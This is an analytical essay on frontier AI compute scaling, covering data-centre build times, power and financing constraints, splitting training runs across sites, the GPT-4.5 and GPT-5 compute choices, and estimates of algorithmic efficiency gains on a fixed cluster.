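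Whether Fairwater opened early or late depends on which of Microsoft's plans we use. In March 2025 Microsoft expected the first buildings to be complete by late 2026. In September 2025 it announced that the site would go online in early 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces 'world's most powerful' AI data center*. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* dates the opening to 16 April, which is months ahead of the first plan but on time at best against the second. Even that date is uncertain, because The Energy Mag's *Microsoft’s $3.3B Fairwater AI Data Center Goes Live Ahead of Schedule* (2026) noted that Microsoft hadn't made clear whether anything was running there yet. Oladimeji (2026) reports that Microsoft confirmed full operation of the first data centre on 23 June.

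Fairwater started slowly for reasons that may not apply elsewhere. Its first building has more than three times the IT power of one at Abilene, and Microsoft paused the second phase in January 2025. Microsoft later replaced the layout for the rest of the campus with a nine-building design. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected the whole campus to be running by September 2027, but it now expects May 2028. The later date assumes an average two-year build from the new groundwork.

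Epoch AI expects these dates to be right to within three months about 80 per cent of the time for sites that have held the computing record, and to within six months for other sites. A four-month slip is therefore close to the limit of what the method can detect, but the gap between 15 and 43 months is too large to be a measurement error.

### Power, chips, opposition and money

The wait for a grid connection has already changed how developers build. At least three of the seven US sites in Stargate, a $500 billion programme by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, will use on-site gas plants to avoid the queue for the grid, according to Epoch AI. This probably saves time but costs more. Developers who generate their own power also have to wait for turbine makers to fill their orders, rather than for the utility to connect them.

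Six of the seven sites began construction between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Epoch expects five of them to be complete in the fourth quarter of 2028, about three years after they started, and gives no date for the sixth, in Ohio. Because the five sites are so different, their identical finish dates suggest that Epoch used a rule of thumb rather than estimating each one separately. The first buildings at these sites should open much sooner. The developer of the Shackelford County site in Texas planned to hand over the first of its ten buildings in late 2026, a little over a year after construction began.

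Chip supply matters less for one site than for the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google-designed TPU chips reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, more than the whole of Colossus 2. But many sites compete for these chips, and Epoch AI estimates that upgrading an existing chip factory takes about two years and building a new one takes four to five. Makers also package each processor with memory chips from other factories, so a memory shortage can delay accelerators even when processors are plentiful.

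Local opposition is harder to forecast. Lordstown, Ohio, which has a Stargate site, has banned future data centres, and residents have opposed Stargate's Michigan site. Concern about water is one reason at least six of the seven sites will have closed-loop cooling, which doesn't evaporate water. Epoch AI considers political opposition a real risk to the programme but doesn't estimate the delay it might cause.

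Epoch AI argues that money isn't the immediate limit. Its evidence is the nearly $50 billion of debt funding an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion pays for more than 1 GW of TPU systems, and another $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites, which different developers can build at the same time.

Broadcom agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the chip debt, and Google gave similar support for the data centres, so lenders didn't rely on Anthropic alone. The $4.5 billion of chip debt without Broadcom's backing pays 8.5 per cent interest, while the largest backed portion pays 5.75 per cent, partly because the backed lenders are also repaid first.

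Palladium argues that such deals spread risk less than they appear to, because almost all depend on the same few companies. It cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the world will spend $2.9 trillion on data centres through 2028, about half of which must come from outside the largest cloud companies. Those companies have less cash to spare than before. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

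Abilene is Palladium's main example. OpenAI had planned to expand the campus by nearly a gigawatt, but the deal collapsed after its forecasts changed. Palladium blames a structure that depended on one dominant customer and couldn't adapt when that customer changed its plans. Yet Microsoft then took on the neighbouring 900 MW site with the same builder, Crusoe, and Epoch AI expects the first part to open in September 2027. Both arguments about finance can be right, because lenders may lend freely now and still withdraw together if one large customer fails.

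China's state-led programme avoids some of these negotiations but still risks building the wrong thing. Palladium writes that developers there had completed only 150 of more than 500 announced data-centre projects by the end of 2024. It cites local reports that about 80 per cent of the new capacity stood idle.

### How slow sites produce fast records

According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. No one has built a gigawatt campus that quickly.

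| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 690,000 |
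| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,110,000 |

The record for largest training cluster can rise every few months even if each campus takes years to build, because companies start building at different times and open their sites in stages. When Colossus 1 took the record in September 2024, crews had already cleared ground at Fairwater Wisconsin and Abilene. By the time Colossus 2 took it in June 2026, several larger sites were under construction.

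If the record grows by a factor of g each year and construction takes L years, a new site must be g^L times as large as the record at the start of construction to be the largest when it opens. A doubling every seven months is growth of about 3.3-fold a year, so a two-year project has to be about eleven times the size of the current record holder. When work at Abilene began in mid-2024, the leading sites had about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The finished campus has ten times as many, but it took 29 months to build. The trend grows about 18-fold in that time, and Abilene has never held the record.

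The record for power has grown more slowly than the record for computing power, doubling every ten months, or about 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Since computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, computing power per watt rose about 1.4-fold a year, mostly because of newer chips. By November 2026, the largest site had about 1 GW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks New Carlisle first with 1,037 MW, while another Epoch AI listing ranks Colossus 2 ahead of it with 1,246 MW. Individual estimates can easily be off by a factor of 1.4, so these figures don't reliably show which site is larger.

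The seven-month doubling time is based on only ten record-setting data points. When Epoch AI varied the data within their likely errors, yearly growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold. That range includes the older trend in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a doubling every nine months (about 2.5-fold a year), so it isn't clear that growth has sped up.

Longer construction times slow growth if larger sites take longer to build than smaller ones. If every site instead took the same extra year and developers planned for it, each record would arrive a year later but the growth rate would stay the same. Epoch AI argues that larger sites do take longer, and estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing stock adds about a year of lead time. At 3.3-fold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes 1.9 years. An extra year makes that 2.9 years and cuts growth to about 2.2-fold a year.

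Epoch's essay suggests that a trillion-dollar cluster might arrive around 2035 rather than 2030. OpenAI, the company in the example, had about $15 billion of computing equipment, so it needs slightly less than two tenfold increases to reach a trillion dollars. Adding a year for each would delay the cluster by only about two years. Epoch gets a longer delay because it assumes that investors want to see returns from one increase before they pay for the next, so the waits accumulate. Anthropic's lenders did not wait for such returns, and committed most of their money before its revenue jumped in 2026.

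The essay also allows that lead times may grow by only four months per tenfold increase, and notes that Colossus 1 took just 122 days. Its argument applies more directly to a company's whole stock of chips than to its largest training run, which can keep growing for a year or two if the company gives training a larger share of its chips. Growth in the size of the largest single site shows no clear slowdown so far, but Epoch AI expects a pause, with no site much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when several big projects should bring the largest site's size back to its trend.

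### Working back from a release date

Suppose a developer wants to release a model on 1 December 2028 and to pre-train it on a new campus the size of Abilene. Post-training and safety tests are assumed to take three months, since leading developers don't publish these times. Pre-training takes 100 days, in line with the runs described earlier. Construction takes 29 months, as it did at Abilene. Finding the site and securing permits and power takes another six months, which is optimistic if none of this work has already been done.

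| Latest date | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Choose the site and its power capacity |
| December 2025 | Begin clearing the ground |
| August 2027 | Order the last chips, with six months for delivery and three for installation |
| May 2028 | Fix the model's architecture and start pre-training |
| September 2028 | Finish pre-training and begin post-training |
| December 2028 | Release the model |

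The developer has to choose the size of the site almost three and a half years before the release. At Colossus 2's pace, ground clearing could start as late as February 2027. If the campus took as long as Fairwater's first building, work would have had to start in August 2025.

The developer has to settle only the power capacity this early and can choose its chips much later. Epoch AI projects 4.2 million H100-equivalents for the 2 GW campus in Shackelford County, against 1 million for Abilene's 1.2 GW. The newer site would have about 2.5 times as much computing power per gigawatt because it should get later chips. However, Palladium points out that substations and cooling systems designed for one generation of chips can lose value with the next, which limits the choice.

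Most of the spending can also come late in the build. About a third of a site's cost is for land, buildings and utilities, and the rest is for computing equipment that arrives near the end. Anthropic's lenders plan to release the money for chips in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive.

If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Epoch assumed when estimating the best length for a training run, they improve about 14-fold between ground clearing and the first day of training. By then the developer might want a different architecture, several smaller models or much more reasoning training. The same chips can do all of these, so a change of research direction doesn't waste the site. Misjudging total demand is more serious, because the developer must then find another user for the surplus or wait years for more capacity.

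A developer that chose its site at the end of 2026 could start training on the whole campus in autumn 2028 if it built at Colossus 2's pace, or in late 2029 if it built at Abilene's. It could start sooner if it could buy a half-built site, or if the run didn't need the whole campus.

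## Whether the largest run needs one larger data centre

A developer that has outgrown its largest cluster may not have to wait for a new one. It could join several sites together or reassign chips from its other work. It could also look for progress that doesn't require a larger run. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, argues that the leading companies have already found such progress. Glenn Lockwood supported the training of a very large model at Microsoft before he moved to VAST, a data-storage company.

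### Joining several sites together

Developers normally train large models synchronously, so every part of the cluster finishes a step before any part begins the next. They can split such a run between sites much as they split it between groups of chips, keeping a full copy of the model at each site. At every step the sites exchange and average their gradients, which record how each weight should change, so the copies stay identical.

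A gradient contains one number for every parameter, so larger models create more traffic. If the sites form a ring and pass data to their neighbours in both directions, each exchange takes about

time = d + P × b / W,

where d is the signal delay, P is the number of parameters, b is the number of bits per parameter and W is the capacity of each link in bits per second. An ordinary business internet connection might carry 10 gigabits per second with a delay of a tenth of a second. At 16 bits per parameter, it would need a full second to exchange the gradient of a model with only 560 million parameters.

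Companies can lay their own fibre instead. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through an extreme case, a 10 GW run on 3.7 million GPUs at 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare, and 4,800 km of fibre would connect them. The run would use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times as much as Grok 4's training.

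| Quantity | Value in Epoch's example |
|---|---|
| Model | 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion active |
| Training text | 2,000 trillion tokens |
| Batch | 1.1 billion tokens |
| Steps in 100 days | 1.8 million, at 4.8 seconds each |
| Capacity of each link | 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) per second |
| Time to send one gradient | 0.19 seconds |
| Signal delay | 0.02 seconds |

Each exchange would take about 4.5 per cent as long as a step. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would take less than five days longer than at a single site. The links would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of what it would cost to build the data centres.

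The low overhead depends on long steps, and the batch size in the example is an extrapolation far beyond any published run. If the largest useful batch were half as big, the run would need twice as many steps, and the overhead would double to 9 per cent. The developer could fix this by doubling the capacity of the links, which would add only roughly $150 million on Epoch's prices because most of the cost of fibre is digging the trench.

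In *Multi-Datacenter Training*, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) were more worried about distance. They thought ordinary synchronous training would struggle with the 43 milliseconds a signal takes to cross the United States and return. But that delay is only about 1 per cent of a five-second step, so waiting for one exchange per step would slow training only slightly. Splitting individual layers or matrices between distant sites would be much harder, because the chips would have to exchange data many times within each step.

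Slow or broken equipment could cause more trouble than distance. One chip that runs 10 per cent slower than the others slows the whole synchronous run by 10 per cent. Patel and colleagues describe a ByteDance run in which a growing number of slow chips cut utilisation from 40 to 30 per cent. Long-distance links add more things that can fail, and a site that stalls holds up all the others.

### Exchanging results less often

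Sites can also train without exchanging results at every step. In the best-known method, DiLoCo, each site trains alone for H steps and then calculates how much its weights have changed. The sites average these changes, apply the average to a shared model, and all continue from that model. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that this reduces the number of exchanges by roughly a factor of H. If the sites in Epoch's example exchanged results every 500 steps, links of about 10 terabits per second would keep the slowdown to 5 per cent. That is about a six-hundredth of the capacity they would otherwise need.

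The copies drift apart between exchanges, and their average may be worse than a model trained in one piece. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that earlier experiments with up to eight copies matched the prediction error of ordinary training. Researchers had tried the method on models of up to 10 billion parameters and cut communication by as much as 500-fold, but they had rarely checked how well the models performed on practical tasks after fine-tuning.

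In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), sites mix their results only approximately, without waiting for every copy of the model to agree. This kept the chips busier and made the run more robust to communication failures, while the models learned about as well as with standard DiLoCo. The results are encouraging, but a frontier developer would take a large risk by relying on them for a model hundreds of times bigger.

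### Runs that have spanned several clusters

Google has split frontier runs for years. It trained the first Gemini model across several sites, with several clusters at each, according to a company statement quoted by Lockwood. Every group of 4,096 chips held a copy of the model, and the groups trained synchronously. For Gemini 2.5, Google used several buildings close to each other, according to Epoch AI.

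Lockwood also reports that OpenAI has confirmed using several clusters to train GPT-4.5, its largest model of early 2025. He doesn't say how far apart they were. Epoch AI bases its estimate of the run on Microsoft's campus in Goodyear, Arizona, so the clusters may have been close together.

Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart, the longest distance in these accounts. Microsoft says its network between AI data centres carries up to 400 terabits per second and can support training across regions. A single link of that capacity could exchange the gradient of a ten-trillion-parameter model in 0.4 seconds. Each link in Epoch's much larger example would need 15 times that capacity.

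There is good evidence that developers can split a frontier run between nearby sites. The evidence that they can split one between sites thousands of kilometres apart is mostly calculations and smaller tests, although none of these shows a fundamental obstacle.

### What splitting a run does not solve

A split run still needs as many chips and as much power. The 10 GW example would need around $150 billion of server racks, with about as much computing power as all the AI chips in use when Epoch AI made the estimate.

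Linking sites lets a developer train a model on all the chips it can connect, not just those at its largest site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total computing power at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100-equivalents. The largest single site in the world then had about 470,000. If OpenAI had been able to link all its chips, its largest run could have been 3.7 times as big as that site allowed. Frontier training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, and at that rate it takes about ten months to grow 3.7-fold. Linking sites could therefore let OpenAI reach that scale up to ten months sooner, but it would need more chips to go further.

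Splitting a run across sites could also help a developer get power sooner. Epoch AI reports that requests to connect more than 200 MW to the US grid take over 55 months to process, and that utilities are often reluctant to commit several gigawatts to one AI company. Utilities may find it easier to supply several smaller sites in different regions. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get the power, and to use widely separated sites mainly for runs above 10 GW. A single campus is simpler to manage and can run training methods that need much heavier communication.

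### What a developer's other chips are doing

The second alternative is to use chips the developer already has. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, by Epoch's estimate, and another $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models for users). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that only 9.6 per cent of the research and development spending went on the final training runs of released models. The share was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers.

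The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher because they usually keep chips busier than experiments do. The OpenAI figures also rely on investor documents that included projections for the fourth quarter.

OpenAI probably could not have trained a model with ten times the compute, because a final run needs all its chips at once and lasts only part of the year. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably starting in May 2024. OpenAI's total computing power grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later. If it grew steadily, OpenAI had around 200,000 in the middle of 2024, and the GPT-4.5 run used between a fifth and a half of them. Even if OpenAI had stopped everything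 else, the run could have been only two to five times as large.

Stopping everything else would also have been self-defeating, because developers use the experiments to decide how to set up the final run. OpenAI could more realistically raise the share for final runs to MiniMax's 22.6 per cent. That would allow about 2.4 times as much training, or roughly six months of growth at the recent rate.

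### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, shows that a developer may choose a smaller final run even when it has more chips. Each earlier numbered GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to reasoning training, which had become a way to improve a model with much less compute.

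Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning methods let them reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer spending $2 million on post-training could cut its pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million and still match the original model's performance. The factor of ten is rough because the saving varies from test to test.

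OpenAI could still have applied reasoning training to GPT-4.5, or started an even larger model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, data and compute for the necessary experiments. Reasoning training is also slower on a larger model because it takes longer to generate each solution. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had expected a GPT-5 since 2023. OpenAI therefore did as much reasoning training as it could on a smaller model.

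OpenAI made progress with a smaller final run, which is an exception to the idea that cluster size determines the next step. Its immediate problem was the time and compute for experiments. But its total development compute probably rose, since its spending on research and development compute was on course to go from $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

The saving also becomes harder to repeat. While post-training is 1 per cent of total training compute, a developer can triple it and barely increase the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. Starting from 1 per cent of pre-training compute, post-training would match pre-training after eight months, and further increases would then require a much larger overall budget. For this reason Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

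### Competition from users and the search for small sites

Reasoning training also competes with users for chips. Generating practice solutions is nearly the same work as answering a user's question, so the same racks suit both. In 2024, about three quarters of OpenAI's spending went on research and development. In 2025, its compute was split about evenly between inference and research and development. If those proportions also applied to its chips at the end of each year, the chips available for research and development roughly tripled while its total computing power grew 4.5-fold.

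Inference is much easier to spread across sites than pre-training, because a small group of chips can answer a question without waiting for any other site. This helps to explain why OpenAI and Anthropic, which have signed deals for hundreds of megawatts or more, are also looking for sites of only 20 to 30 MW. NDTV Profit's *AI Compute Race*, relaying a CNBC report, describes talks about such sites by both companies in the Nordic countries and the United States, and by Anthropic in Britain. OpenAI told CNBC that "different workloads need different infrastructure" but wouldn't discuss particular deals.

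OpenAI and Anthropic want smaller data centres because the sites can be ready sooner. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*, presents them as extra capacity while the companies wait for gigawatt projects. The property company JLL expects inference to grow from 9 per cent of the world's data-centre workload in 2025 to 37 per cent in 2030, and training to stay at about 13 or 14 per cent.

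With the same chips, chip density and utilisation as Epoch's 10 GW example, a 25 MW site would hold about 9,000 GPUs and could perform about 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. That is about six times GPT-4's estimated training compute, but a quarter of Grok 4's. Such a site is too small for a frontier run on its own, but it can free chips for one on a larger campus by taking over users' requests.

### Lockwood's case against giant clusters

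Lockwood goes further and argues that developers no longer need giant clusters to make better models. In his account, Microsoft and OpenAI concluded from GPT-4's success in 2023 that a far larger machine would produce a far better model. Microsoft built the machine and OpenAI trained the model. OpenAI released it in February 2025, announced its withdrawal two months later and shut it down in July. Lockwood doesn't name the model, but the dates and price fit GPT-4.5.

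He thinks the result didn't justify the effort. Specialists had to watch the run day and night, on new hardware that failed in unfamiliar ways. The finished model also cost users 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. If both models had the same profit margin and GPT-4o ran on one server with eight H100s, as Lockwood assumes, the larger model needed about 120 GPUs to answer a single request.

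Meanwhile, OpenAI had released its first reasoning model to a much better reception. Lockwood infers that OpenAI trained this model on an older, smaller cluster, because the two releases were close together and Microsoft had announced only one new giant machine. The inference is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Lockwood concludes that the old relationship between scale and quality had failed, and that companies should look for better methods instead.

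Other evidence suggests that GPT-4.5 was about as good as its pre-training compute would predict. tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used eight of Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how test scores rise with compute. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, was on or above the resulting trend. It could still have been a commercial disappointment if a cheaper method produced better results. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

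Lockwood also has data on about two dozen production training runs, which suggest that developers now prefer to train moderately sized models for hours or days rather than very large ones for weeks or months. A shorter run is easier to staff, and a team finds out sooner if the model is going wrong. But he doesn't identify the developers or say whether these were final pre-training runs. The published pre-training runs described earlier all took at least three weeks, so his sample may include many experiments and post-training runs.

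Shorter runs don't necessarily need smaller clusters, either. Lockwood's own example is a month of training on 10,000 GPUs, which he says would take three days on 100,000. The critical batch size limits how much a developer can shorten a run by adding GPUs, but within that limit, faster training is a reason to want a large cluster.

Lockwood argues that companies keep building larger data centres mostly because of sunk costs. Microsoft bought the land for its Wisconsin campus in 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, and couldn't easily change course. Sunk costs explain the buildings better than the chips, which arrive near the end of construction, so companies could have cut their chip orders after GPT-4.5. OpenAI instead committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. But much of that may be for inference and reasoning training, so it doesn't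 necessarily show that OpenAI needs one giant pre-training run.

### Did GPT-4.5 arrive too early?

Another explanation for GPT-4.5's short life is that the hardware to serve such a large model cheaply wasn't yet available in quantity. Outside forecasters make this case from chip specifications and prices. The parameter counts that follow are their estimates or simple calculations, because the developers don't publish them.

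To generate each token, a model's chips have to read its weights and the stored keys and values of earlier tokens from memory. Chips within one server or rack exchange data very quickly. If a model needs several servers, each token usually has to pass through them in turn, which slows down answers.

If half of the memory holds weights at four bits each and the rest holds keys and values, one terabyte has room for a model of one trillion parameters. A server with eight H100s has 0.64 terabytes of memory, while a rack of 72 GB200 chips has about 14. The forecasters put GPT-4.5 at around 7 trillion parameters, so it would need about 11 H100 servers or half of a GB200 rack.

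Lockwood's 120 GPUs have enough memory for 9.6 trillion parameters at four bits each, or 4.8 trillion at eight bits, so his estimate, which he worked out from prices, is compatible with one the forecasters derived from training compute. Lockwood treats the high cost as a reason to stop building such large models, but much of the extra cost would disappear once a company had enough of the new racks. Those racks would also speed up reasoning training on a large model, and Epoch AI thinks the slowness of that training was one of the things that held OpenAI back.

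The forecasters think developers made their models larger in 2026, after the new racks arrived, which suggests that size was still worthwhile. They estimate that the largest models, probably including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have 10 to 20 trillion parameters. Clusters also grew, from about 100,000 H100s for the largest runs behind 2025's models to the equivalent of 200,000 H100s for those behind 2026's.

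These counts are weaker evidence than they look. The forecasters assume a training budget of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and an ideal ratio of 120 tokens per active parameter. Substituting D = 120N into the formula for training compute gives

N = √(C / 720),

or about 1.3 trillion active parameters. They then assume that the whole model is eight times as large, which gives about 10 trillion. The calculation shows what size would suit the assumed budget, so it can't confirm that developers actually trained such models. Prices provide some independent support. OpenAI charged twice as much per token for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.4, for example, though a higher price can also mean a higher profit margin.

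If the forecasters are right, cluster size will become more important again. They expect racks with over 100 terabytes of memory to be widely available in 2028. Companies could then serve larger models than they had the compute to pre-train. The forecasters expect the largest pre-training run behind a 2028 model to use about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 15 times their figure for 2026. It would ideally use 900 trillion tokens of text, but they assume only about 200 trillion different tokens exist, so some of the benefit might be lost. The run would need about 3 GW, roughly three times the power of the largest site in 2026. A developer would have to build a much larger campus or split the run between several sites.

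## What better algorithms add on a fixed cluster

A developer whose cluster isn't growing can still train better models by getting more out of the same chips. Researchers measure such gains as effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain.

The efficiency gain is the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen since a reference date. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from better training data.

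The cluster of 100,000 H100s described earlier can do about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 87 days. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a run of the same length that starts a year later produces a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or a cluster three times as large, with the old methods. A run already under way doesn't benefit unless the developer can introduce the new methods partway through. If the developer trains one 87-day model after another, each has about 1.3 times the effective compute of the one before.

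A threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency equals about eight months of growth in frontier training compute at its recent rate. A developer that waits a year for a new cluster keeps improving its models but falls behind a rival with the same methods and more chips.

### How fast algorithms improve

In an early measurement from image recognition, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching AlexNet, a landmark model of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such results depend heavily on the test and the score chosen. Algorithms look unimportant when the score is easy enough for early models to reach with a little more compute, but seem to account for nearly all the progress when it is so hard that those models might have needed an almost unlimited amount.

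The best-known estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Using models from 2012 to 2023, it found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about three each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites this estimate along with two similar figures, including a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

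Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and a different method. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score for each model, and assumed that

score = k × ln(training compute) + b.

Here k is how much the score rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same methods gives an average k of 0.168 across three generations of Llama. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

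The three generations, however, give very different answers. The yearly gain is about fourfold with the k of Llama 2 alone and about twentyfold with that of Llama 3.1. Including statistical error widens the range to a factor of 1 to 50. The range is this wide mainly because k is estimated from only twelve models.

The highest of these estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group concerned with the dangers of AI. Unlike the others, it measures how quickly other developers can match a capability after someone first reaches it. For each capability level, the author tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach it so far, and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold.

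One capability level gave a rate of almost 30,000-fold a year, so the average is sensitive to outliers. A commenter on the full post suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the results, but the author removed both and still got a median of 16 and an average of 44. However, developers who are catching up can train on the outputs of stronger models and copy proven methods. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to learn from, so these rates probably overstate what it can gain on a fixed cluster.

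| Estimate | Yearly gain | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7× | Image recognition, 2012–2019 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3× | Language-model pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | About 6× (1–50×) | The most capable models |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | About 9× (3–40×) | The models with the best algorithms and data |
| MIRI | 16–60× | Catching up, 2023–2025 |
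| Epoch AI | About 10× (2–50×) | One researcher's guess for all training, including post-training |

Most of these figures come from released models, and few developers publish their training compute. Tests also become less informative over time, as developers learn to train for them. Threefold a year is a reasonable working figure for pre-training, but it may be off by a factor of two or more.

### Gains that grow with the cluster

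All of these estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same factor of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by training small models with and without particular innovations. Together, these innovations reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold. The researchers were trying to explain an estimated 22,000-fold reduction between 2012 and 2023, based on Ho and colleagues' 2024 data.

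They found that most of the missing gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, with the transformer. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of training, from needing 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of loss to needing 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, this trend accounts for a 352-fold gain. Another 3.7-fold came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which also matters more at larger scale. With the smaller innovations included, the total gain was about 3,360-fold.

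Part of the measured progress in algorithms came from running the same transformer on more chips, which a developer with a fixed cluster cannot do. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency appears to improve by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the yearly improvement against that baseline is zero.

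*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this, in which

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more compute.

Real progress is unlikely to be that rigid. The same paper suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large clusters because they expected clusters to grow. If so, researchers who expect a fixed cluster might find other kinds of gain. Ho and colleagues looked for efficiency gains that change with scale in their 2024 data and found hardly any. Gundlach's team trained no model with more than 30 million parameters, so its 2023 figures extrapolate the LSTM results across at least five orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI adds that models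 recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured progress with compute held constant. They trained small models on different combinations of open model designs and public text collections, using one of each from several years between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvement cut the compute needed 12-fold for data and 3.7-fold for model design.

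Multiplying these gains gives 44-fold, but the newest design and data together improved efficiency by only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap. Their separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the combined gain was 7.9-fold. Multiplying the savings claimed for individual methods therefore overstates what a developer will get from using them all.

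A rate of 1.57 is probably too low for a frontier developer. The experiment left out post-training and synthetic data, and its runs were about thirty million times smaller than a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Patel and Han themselves argue that many design changes matter mostly because they keep very large runs stable, which a small run can't measure. However, data quality may matter less in very large runs, because large models have the capacity to learn from worse text.

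### Which improvements have to wait for a new run

How soon a developer benefits from an improvement depends on whether it fits a model that is already in training.

| Improvement | Earliest use |
|---|---|
| Faster chip code, and often less precise number formats | Partway through a run |
| Better data mix, longer context window | Partway through, for the remaining text |
| Added modules that predict further ahead | Partway through, after some separate training |
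| Post-training and inference methods | After pre-training |
| New tokeniser, number and size of experts, most changes to attention | A new run |

Kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip, are among the easiest parts of the training software to replace. FlashAttention, for example, computes attention faster without changing the number of operations. If a new kernel makes a 100-day run 20 per cent faster from day 50, the second half does 60 days' work and the whole run does 10 per cent more. This raises utilisation rather than algorithmic efficiency, but the developer still gets more training from the same cluster.

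*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes several other changes made partway through training. MiniMax trained the 230-billion-parameter model on 19.9 trillion tokens, then switched to a mix with more high-quality text and long documents for the last 9.3 trillion. It also extended the context window from 8,000 to 192,000 tokens in stages.

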